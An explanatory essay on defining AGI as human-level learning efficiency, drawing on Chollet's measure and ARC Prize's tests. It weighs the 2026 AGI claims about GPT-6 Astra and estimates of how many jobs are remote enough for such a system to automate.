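# AGI defined as human-level learning ability, and whether it would automate every remote job

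## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing. There is no agreed definition more precise than that. Some researchers define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. From here on, AGI has this meaning unless otherwise noted. The learning threshold is the point at which a system first meets this definition, and a human-level learner is a system at or past that point.

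If AGI is a machine that learns as well as a person, it seems that it could learn any job that people do entirely through a computer. Its arrival would then make every such job, or *remote job*, automatable.

An early version of the idea appears in *What is AGI?*, an explainer published in the early 2010s by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI imagined a vocational exam for every economically important job and conceded that probably no single human could pass a long list of them. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each. An AGI, with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep, would "presumably" train itself in all the skills much sooner. This version relies on the machine having several advantages over people, while the claim above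 requires only that it match a person at learning.

### Defining AGI by performance or by learning

Most definitions of AGI concern performance, meaning what a system can do now. The best known comes from the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that such a system must both be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each step. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted that the charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or which tasks qualify.

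Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier proposed an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. To pass, AI programs must at least have the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. Sarma and colleagues also listed a more demanding standard from recent forecasting work, which requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. They took this to mean that the system could automate almost all remote cognitive work, given adequate resources.

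AGI can also be defined using tests of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests, adapts tests of each for machines, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. In 2025 GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially poor results on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%, yet an employee who retained nothing from one day to the next would not keep most jobs for long.

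Learning-based definitions of AGI instead depend on what a system can learn to do. One, which *AGI Progress Report* took from Wikipedia, is the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that human beings or other animals can". ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, follows the researcher François Chollet in looking for the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle new problems. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, observed that people once considered knowing many facts a hallmark of intelligence, but that encyclopedias and the internet have led them to value fluid intelligence more.

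A system could meet either sort of definition without meeting the other. MIRI's example was a "Kludge AI", which joins the best specialised programs into one system. With enough programs, it might pass Nilsson's test for every job on a fixed list but fail at the first job not on the list. Conversely, a human-level learner, like a bright school-leaver, might be unable to do the work of a tax adviser or a claims handler on its first day. It would also fail the charter's test, although it could learn either job in the time a person takes.

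If AGI means a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, then it is nearly true by definition that AGI could do most jobs. If AGI is instead defined as human-level learning ability, its ability to do those jobs is an inference, which could be wrong. But that inference reaches a broader conclusion, covering every remote job, including those that no developer has prepared a system for.

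### The declarations of September 2026

The ambiguity began to matter in practice when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that Astra might come to be seen as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. When pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another reporter's account of the briefing, which Siegler quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

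Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had an interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that the company had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had also said that AGI was here in March, in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman, but that time he was applying an eccentric test. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had proposed asking whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) noted that the September post didn't mention this test.

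The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. This partly conflicts with a report in The Next Web that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrased as systems generally smarter than humans. That paraphrase differs from the charter's wording, doesn't mention work, and fits poorly with Brockman's own description of AGI as a spiritual concept.

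Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition, and neither Brockman nor Huang chose one. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, would have been the natural evidence for the charter's standard, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found no GDPval result in the launch materials. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of the well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he described an AI that needed three hours of supervision to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That AI was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so the example tells us little about Astra.

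Other researchers put the date earlier or later. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but they could do an open-ended range of things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Bach would expect it to have read far less than a person and to learn much better. Astra had just done very well on ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, and Information Age reported that ARC Prize saw meaningful progress but was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

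None of this shows whether a particular remote job can now be automated. A system could found a billion-dollar company by building one popular app and still be unable to do payroll work. The claim about remote jobs depends on how Astra, or any other model, acquires new abilities.

### How a present model comes by an ability

A large language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the text it produces in response to a given input. It can gain an ability in four main ways. Developers control two of these, which change the weights before release. The other two operate while the model is in use and do not change the weights. A bookkeeping job can illustrate what each contributes.

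**Pretraining** comes first. Developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights slightly after each attempt to make the right word more likely. As Musser explained, good predictions require grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. For example, a model that predicts accounting textbooks well has learned double-entry bookkeeping. During pretraining, it cannot learn anything missing from the text, such as events after the training data ends or a firm's private records.

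**Reinforcement learning** then works through practice. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program or filling in a spreadsheet, and a scoring procedure rates the result. The training process then adjusts the weights to make successful moves more likely. A model might become quick and reliable at reconciling bank statements this way, if somebody has built practice tasks and a way to score them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traced the idea to Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed building a "child machine" and having a teacher instruct it with rewards and punishments. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend). Trained-in skills are abilities that a developer builds in before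 release, through either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

**In-context learning** happens within a single session. The model adapts its output to the instructions, documents or worked examples the user supplies, and the adaptation is lost when the session ends. Astra can take in about 1.05 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a Hebrew-language report on the launch. That is roughly 800,000 words of English, enough for a firm's accounting manual and many of its past invoices. Astra's training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, according to the same report, so anything later has to be supplied through its context.

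**Saved notes** are the usual remedy. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, stores text the model has written and puts it back into the context of a later session. A note might record that one client always pays late and that another wants invoices split by site. Such facts are local knowledge, which a worker can learn only from dealing with a particular employer, client or project. Pretraining cannot supply them, however much public text a developer collects.

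People still disagree about whether notes are enough. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AI agents were so useful because they could write things down, and asked whether AGI would also need a model that learns continuously. Brockman thought the system had to be able to learn from you and adapt to your needs, but regarded it as a detail whether the memory sits in the weights, in a scratchpad or somewhere else. Brockman recalled that two years earlier people in the field would have said very long contexts were essential, but a scratchpad with shorter contexts had gone "unreasonably far".

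Brockman is right that the learning definition does not depend on mechanism. A system that learned any job from notes as efficiently as a person learns it would qualify. But that condition is hard to meet, because people improve at a job partly through practice that they could not put into words, and a note holds only what somebody or something has written down. Notes can also become outdated. OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that show its models how the company does things, and Brockman said that a number of these now make Astra perform worse. Astra could find better approaches than the ones in the instructions. This is a good sign for the model's general ability, but it also means that someone has to notice when a saved lesson has stopped helping.

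### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A *task* is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling one month's bank statement. A *job* is the whole set of tasks that one employer expects of one worker. A bookkeeper's job might include reconciling statements, phoning a client who pays late and handling an awkward question about a director's expenses. An *occupation* is a category of similar jobs, such as bookkeeper. People who talk carelessly about automation tend to confuse the three. A machine that handles nine of a bookkeeper's ten tasks may save a firm a lot of money and may let three people do the work of four, but it does not make any of those jobs fully automatable.

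A job is *automatable* when a machine could do all of it acceptably at a competitive cost, and *automated* when machines actually do it. Nilsson came to a similar distinction with the employment test, which first required programs to be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Nilsson then required only the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone had done so, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did.

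Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. These stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The claim about remote jobs is only that AGI could automate them, so steady employment in the year after AGI arrived would not refute it.

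The claim also depends on how much the machine costs to run. In the learning definition, efficiency refers to how many examples, attempts or hours of instruction a learner needs. The definition doesn't limit computing costs. If a human-level learner cost more to run than a bookkeeper's salary, the bookkeeper's job would not be automatable, even if the learner could master it completely.

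## What human-level learning ability means

The definition of AGI as human-level learning ability comes from ARC Prize. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest wording, under which a system must be able to acquire "any skill a human can" and need no more to do so than people need. *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of the foundation's tests, gives a shorter one, a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". Both go back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposed a formula for intelligence.

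Chollet complained that AI researchers kept measuring skill at particular tasks when they were interested in the ability to learn new ones. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required all of rational thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, though only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below the professionals' level had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet argued that developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, neither of which makes the system better at learning something else.

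### Chollet's measure

Chollet instead asked how much new skill a system gets out of what it starts with and what it experiences. The answer depends on the *scope*, the set of tasks being considered. Each task has a value, based on how much we care about it, and a threshold of skill that counts as good enough.

The other terms rely on algorithmic complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Suppose we had the shortest program that does a task well enough, and call it the solution. Then:

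- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system meets in training, again as a share of the solution. Information that the system has already absorbed doesn't count.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles every training example. It is high when the real cases differ a lot from the practice cases.

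For each task, the formula is roughly:

value × skill threshold × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses of training the system might go through, counting any that leave it below the threshold as zero. He then averages the result over all the tasks in the scope.

In a made-up example, two systems are learning to assign a firm's invoices to the right accounts, and the solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, which describe what an invoice is. A batch of 100 practice invoices contains another 300. The remaining 500 are not in the batch, so each system has to get them by generalising, for instance by working out how to treat a type of supplier it has not encountered. For both systems, priors are therefore 0.2 and generalization difficulty is 0.5.

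The fast learner absorbs all 300 bits in one pass through the batch. Its experience is 0.3, and its score (leaving out value and threshold, which are the same for both) is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner absorbs 100 bits on each pass, so it needs three passes. Each pass adds to its experience all the bits it had not absorbed before that pass, which is 300 bits, then 200, then 100. Its experience is therefore 0.6, and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625. The two systems end up equally good at the task, but the fast learner scores 60% higher. Two further passes wouldn't lower the fast learner's score, because it has already absorbed the whole batch and they would add nothing to its experience.

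Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real job, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a task. In practice, Chollet advised comparing systems with similar priors on the same tasks, at a fixed level of skill, to see which needed less experience. ARC Prize's language-free tests therefore require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes some basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and that small groups can be counted.

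The formula also differs from the definition of AGI in that it gives an average, so a system could make up for being very bad at learning to negotiate by learning spreadsheets extremely quickly. Because the definition covers *any* skill, a system that couldn't learn one ordinary human skill at a human pace would remain below the learning threshold, however high its average.

Some writers doubt that this is a measure of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. The claim about remote jobs doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns what a machine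 could learn, not whether the machine counts as intelligent. But Chen also warns that "learn well" can mean different things for people and for machines, and that problem does affect the claim about remote jobs.

### Four abilities in one phrase

"Learning as well as a person" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some without the others. One is sample efficiency, which is most of what Chollet's formula measures. A new claims handler at an insurance company has to learn an unfamiliar type of claim from a few examples, where a machine might need thousands.

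The handler must also learn many different things, such as policy wording, the company's software and how to talk to someone whose house has just flooded. Someone who learns one of these quickly may not learn the others quickly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated this with two students in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that AI models were like the first student, only more so. He was describing an earlier generation of models, as the interview took place ten months before GPT-6 Astra.

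The handler should still know in March what they learned in January. Chollet's formalism leaves this out for simplicity and has the learner start each new task with a blank state, though Chollet noted that it could be extended to lifelong learning. Other researchers treat learning and memory as separate abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines learning as acquiring knowledge or skills and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. A system can have one ability and completely lack the other. When Hendrycks and colleagues assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it earned 7 of the 10 available points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and none for long-term memory storage. The storage tests include whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder.

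Even memory involves several abilities. *Real AGI*, a forum post from around September 2024, lists at least four kinds of continuous learning in people: holding things in mind briefly, remembering particular episodes, gradually building knowledge and habits, and learning from what leads to reward. According to the post, AI agents at the time had "one and a fraction" of these.

Finally, the handler has to notice what needs learning. Nobody may ever mention that one garage inflates its repair bills, or that the handler has been misreading an exclusion clause. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) see this as the main gap between children and machines. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child, listen to an adult or stop and think, and switches between these without being told to. An AI model's engineers choose its data, design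 its rewards and decide when to train it, so learning is "outsourced" to human experts. The three researchers propose a controller, System M, that would switch a machine between learning by watching and learning by doing. They also write that models learn essentially nothing once deployed. That is too strong if in-context learning and saved notes count as learning, but their point about who decides what to learn holds either way.

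Human-level learning ability includes knowing how well you are doing. Sutskever's example was a teenager learning to drive, who can tell straight away, without being scored, that they are driving badly, and who is good enough after about ten hours. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of a related ability using a set of games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. But the games are small, and each has a definite winning condition. At work, someone who misreads an exclusion clause may get no sign of the mistake until a customer complains.

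Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning and of metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). A good result on one kind of learning test is therefore weak evidence about the other abilities.

### Hard cases

The definition is hard to apply to some possible systems, such as a model that has already read most of the world's textbooks, which more or less describes current models. Such a model may pass an accountancy exam on its first attempt, but this tells us little about how it learns, because the answers were largely in its priors. Joscha Bach's complaint about models that have to read the entire internet applies here, since that reading was itself learning, and very inefficient. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so it makes no difference which of the two we count the reading as. The formula also gives little penalty for having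 read a lot about other subjects, because it counts only information relevant to the task.

For a job, it seems more natural to measure learning time from the first day of work. Employers don't count a graduate's sixteen years of education as training time. On this view, the textbooks are a legitimate head start. But they don't bring the model to the learning threshold, because the definition covers every skill a human can acquire, including those no textbook describes.

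A system that learns quickly but forgets everything overnight would do well on Chollet's formula, which starts each task from a blank state, but it would fail the ARC Prize definition in any normal sense of "acquire". Saved notes might let it meet that definition. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If rereading its notes every morning restored the whole skill, the system would count as having kept it.

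Suppose a system needs a thousand times as much practice as a person but can get it easily in a simulation. Where a person needs 200 hours, it needs 200,000, and by running a thousand simulations at once it finishes in the same 200 hours. It is still nowhere near the learning threshold, because efficiency here means how much experience it needs, not how long it takes. It might still become an excellent bookkeeper if somebody can build a good enough simulation of bookkeeping. So a system can fall well short of human-level learning and still master many jobs. It would have more trouble with local knowledge, since nobody has a simulator of one particular client.

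Copies that share what they learn are the hardest case. Patel imagined a company placing copies of one model in jobs throughout the economy, where each would learn on the job, and then merging what they had learned. The result would be a single model able to do every job, which people cannot match because they cannot merge their minds. How efficiently such a system learns depends on whether experience is counted per copy or in total. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle ten insurance claims, pool what they learn, and reach a level of skill that takes a person 500 claims. Each copy needed a fiftieth of the person's experience, but the copies together needed twenty times as much as the person.

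Total experience across all copies is a better measure than experience per copy. Copies that pool everything are in effect one learner, and Chollet's formula counts all the information that a learner receives. Per-copy figures would also overstate the model's learning ability where experience is scarce. An insurer with millions of claims has enough experience for a thousand copies to learn from, but a firm with one difficult client has only one stream. If each copy could learn as efficiently as a person without sharing, the model would already be a human-level learner, and sharing would be a further advantage.

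### Which human, and in which unit

The definition doesn't specify which human it means. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A system above the median on all ten of their faculties would match at least half of these people on each one, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then the researchers would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly rule out the combined knowledge of all such adults. Chollet based the range of tasks on what a typical human can learn, but set the skill required on each at the level of a human expert.

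ARC Prize sets the human baseline in its game tests using only the people who succeed. Ten members of the public try each game, and a game qualifies if at least two of them finish it. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, so on the harder levels it is better than a typical member of the public would do. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that any one person could solve them all.

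The requirement to learn "any skill a human can" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the machine must be able to learn any skill that an ordinary person could with enough training. Few people could become simultaneous interpreters or research mathematicians however long they tried, so a machine could meet this standard without being able to learn either job. On the strong reading, it must be able to learn any skill that some human can, as efficiently as the people who are good at learning it. It would then have to learn interpreting as efficiently as a gifted linguist and mathematics as efficiently as a gifted mathematician, which no human does.

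ARC Prize's practice is closer to the strong reading, though it compares the machine with the typical successful learner of each skill, not the most talented. That seems a sensible compromise. By this standard, a human-level learner is far more versatile than any single person, and which remote jobs such a learner could learn depends partly on whether we accept the standard.

The unit of efficiency is just as unsettled. Chollet measured efficiency in terms of information but listed computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives. *ARC-AGI-3* counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them. The designers chose moves because counting them penalises blind trial and error, reflects how much risk a player takes, and allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

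Whether an AI is more efficient than people can depend on the unit of measurement. According to ARC Prize, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A run at that setting cost about $17,300, or roughly $315 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra was thus more efficient in moves but cost about twenty times as much per game. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices, and considered this a closer comparison with AI. For jobs, the wage is surely more relevant, since employers pay for a worker's time.

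The amount of experience a system needs is still the best measure of whether it learns as well as a person. Early mistakes at work affect real clients and colleagues, and they account for much of the expense of training someone. A system that thinks for an hour before each attempt may be inconvenient, but it spares those people the mistakes.

### Rival formulations

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, proposed a test based on remote work, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which can be a computer or a skilled professional. The candidate has internet access, a web browser and Zoom. It might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Neither candidate knows the task in advance, so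 developers can't prepare for that particular task.

This is closer to a real job than any game, and it requires some learning and memory. But it measures performance at the end and doesn't account for priors. A model trained on millions of customer calls could pass the call-centre version while learning almost nothing during the week. One pass would also be weak evidence of ability in other jobs, and Ng doesn't specify how many different exercises a system must pass. A few days may be too short to show whether a system would still be improving after six months.

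Sutskever's position is the closest to the learning definition, though he uses different terms. "A human being is not an AGI", he told Patel, meaning that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. Sutskever took "AGI" to suggest a finished mind that can already do everything. ARC Prize's definition doesn't require this, and on its weak reading an ordinary person would qualify. Sutskever hoped to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and can go off to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would go through a period of trial and error on the job. Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, in contrast to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes one that already can, and Sutskever agreed.

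They disagreed about what would follow. Sutskever expected companies to specialise, because one that had spent heavily on becoming excellent at litigation would have an advantage that others wouldn't want to pay to reproduce. Patel replied that a company with a human-like learner could have a copy learn each job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen. Such specialisation is compatible with human-level learning, since a lawyer who never trained as a surgeon may still have been capable of becoming one.

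In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the goal of generality with that of building a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They consider their proposal close to Chollet's, but object to the word "general" and to using humans as the benchmark.

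Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans seem general only because we don't notice what we are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with computers, they say. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of the three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

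They also argue that specialized systems outperform general ones, and that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method beats the others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Training one system on many tasks can also make it worse at some of them. AlphaFold, which dramatically improved predictions of protein shapes, was built for that one problem.

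Much of this does not affect the learning definition. Chollet had already accepted that human intelligence is highly specialised relative to all conceivable tasks, and the definition requires only the ability to learn the skills that humans can acquire. The theorem is also less relevant than it looks, because it averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no structure that anyone could learn, whereas human jobs have a great deal in common. Interference between tasks is a more serious difficulty, but one learner could produce many specialists, with one copy trained in tax and another in insurance. Humans specialise in a similar way, since accountants and surgeons start out with much the same kind of brain.

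The proposal's choice of unit matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues judge systems by how fast they adapt, and they welcome self-play and large-scale simulation as ways to surpass people. The system that needed 200,000 hours of simulated practice could therefore do well by their measure if it finished quickly enough, and still be far below the learning threshold.

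## Which jobs count as remote work

A human-level learner might be able to learn plumbing, but it would still need hands to fix a pipe. The claim that AGI could automate whole jobs is therefore limited to remote jobs. Estimates of the share of US jobs that are remote, and counts of the share of people who already work from home, range from about a tenth to more than a third.

### Ruling occupations out

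The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home dates from April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had closed many workplaces. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a database of nearly 1,000 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET doesn't record whether people can do an occupation from home, so they searched its surveys of workers' conditions and activities for answers that would rule this out.

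An occupation did not count as remote work if its average respondent used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most respondents worked outdoors every day. Other disqualifying conditions included weekly exposure to disease and work in which dealing directly with the public was very important. An occupation with none of the disqualifying conditions counted as one that people could do entirely from home.

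After matching these labels with the number of people in each occupation, Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for about 46% of all wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than the rest. When they applied the labels to other countries' occupational data, the results correlated fairly well with how many people there reported working from home during the pandemic.

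Still, the tests are lenient. An occupation passes if nothing in the surveys disqualifies it, whether or not the work would be as good from home. Teaching is the clearest example. The method classes 98% of jobs in education, training and libraries as possible from home. Many teachers did teach by video in 2020, but few parents would call that an adequate replacement for school.

### Counting tasks

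Matthew Barnett, in an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wanted to know which work AI agents might take over by controlling a computer. This was a first step towards estimating the effect on economic growth. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person based on its description. He checked a small random sample by hand, and the labels seemed accurate.

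By this count, 34% of tasks are remote. But only 18% of occupations have all three of their most important tasks labelled remote, and about 13% have all of their top five.

When a language model judges which jobs count as remote, the choice of prompt and model probably doesn't matter very much. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score 19,000 O*NET tasks on features that should make automation easier or harder. The results had a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index that used a quite different prompt, and scores from different reasoning models correlated above 0.8. Different models can make the same mistake, though, and Schaal was scoring how easy tasks are to automate, not whether people can do them remotely.

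The share falls from 34% of tasks to 13% of occupations because an occupation counts as remote only if several of its tasks are remote. If remote tasks were scattered at random, the chance that an occupation's top three were all remote would be 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34, or about 4%, and the chance for all five would be under 0.5%. The real figures are much higher because remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. Most of an accountant's tasks are remote, for example, while almost none of a roofer's are. But many occupations mix remote and non-remote tasks, so a machine that could do every remote task in the economy could do the whole of far fewer jobs than the 34% figure suggests.

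### Why the two estimates differ

The 34% and 37% figures measure different things, so their similarity does not mean the two studies agree. Dingel and Neiman's 37% is better compared with the 13% and 18% figures, which also concern whole occupations and are less than half as large.

One plausible explanation, from Barnett, is that the pandemic temporarily changed people's standards. For instance, doctors saw patients by video instead of in a clinic, and the care may have been worse. An estimate of what work can continue in an emergency should include these appointments, but an estimate of what a machine could take over through a computer should probably leave them out, unless patients would also accept them in normal times.

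Weighting may also account for part of the gap. Dingel and Neiman counted jobs, so larger occupations mattered more, while the 13% and 18% are shares of occupations regardless of size. If 10% of occupations were remote and they employed 37% of all workers, both figures would be correct. We would need to weight Barnett's labels by employment to know how much of the disagreement would remain.

Considering only the top five tasks can also misclassify occupations in either direction. An occupation can count as remote even though its sixth-ranked task is an essential site visit, or be excluded because of a fourth-ranked task that half its workers never do.

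### Three occupations

Both methods are simple enough to apply roughly by hand. The examples here use typical duties, so O*NET's survey averages and task rankings might give different answers in some cases.

Dingel and Neiman's tests probably wouldn't rule out the job of a tax accountant who prepares company returns, because the accountant uses email constantly and rarely works outdoors or meets violent people. The job should also pass the task test, because the accountant can work out what a client owes, prepare the return, check a change in the law, advise on it and answer the tax authority's queries without leaving a desk.

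Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are harder to classify. The survey method would exclude the whole occupation because many radiologists are around patients often enough to be exposed to disease every week. If we classify jobs by task instead, the result depends on how many tasks we count. A radiologist can interpret a scan, write the report and discuss it with the referring doctor from anywhere, but has to be in the room to guide a needle for a biopsy. If the biopsy ranks fourth in importance, radiology counts as remote work when we consider only the top three tasks, but not when we consider the top five.

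Estate agency would probably fail the survey test because agents deal with the public all day. Yet most of the work is paperwork and conversation: estimating a price from comparable sales, writing the listing, passing on offers, negotiating and handling the contract. If showing buyers round the house ranked only sixth among an agent's tasks, the occupation would pass even the top-five test. Video tours may be enough in a lockdown, but most buyers want to see a house in person before buying it, so agents who didn't offer viewings would lose business to those who did.

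People with the same job title can also differ in whether their work is remote. A radiologist who reads scans overnight for distant hospitals has a remote job, while a colleague who does biopsies all day does not. In *Work Tasks That Can Be Done from Home*, Adams, Boneva and colleagues used large surveys in the US and the UK and found that the share of tasks people can do from home varies considerably within occupations as well as between them. The pattern was very similar in the two countries. Because the claim is about jobs, it might cover only some of those in an occupation.

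### Legg's rule and the boundary cases

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, told the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry that a job is "potentially at risk" if someone can do it over the internet using only a computer, according to Business Today's *End of work-from-home?* (2025). Storyboard18 calls this the "laptop rule" and lists the equipment it allows: screen, keyboard, camera, speaker, microphone and mouse. Because the rule allows a camera and microphone, it covers call-centre work, online tutoring and video therapy, which are mostly talk.

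"At risk" is weaker than "automatable". Business Today also describes a team of 100 engineers shrinking to 20, which would leave 20 people in a job that meets the rule. Some evidence links remote work with automation. In a working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, Gregor Schubert found that firms that took up remote work early are adopting AI faster than their peers and relying less on new remote hires. That could be because remote work leaves tasks and records in a form that software can use, or because some firms are quick to adopt any new technology.

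The rule works well for a job done wholly on a screen, but many office jobs include something else.

An auditor might spend fifty weeks a year at a computer and two counting stock in clients' warehouses. Read strictly, Legg's rule exempts the auditor, because counting the stock takes more than a laptop. But the firm could ask somebody on site to walk round with a phone camera, and the auditor could then do everything else remotely. This would in effect split the job into a large remote job and a small physical one. The original job isn't remote, but a machine that can do remote work could take over nearly all of its hours. An unnecessary visit, such as an annual trip to headquarters for a team dinner, doesn't affect the classification.

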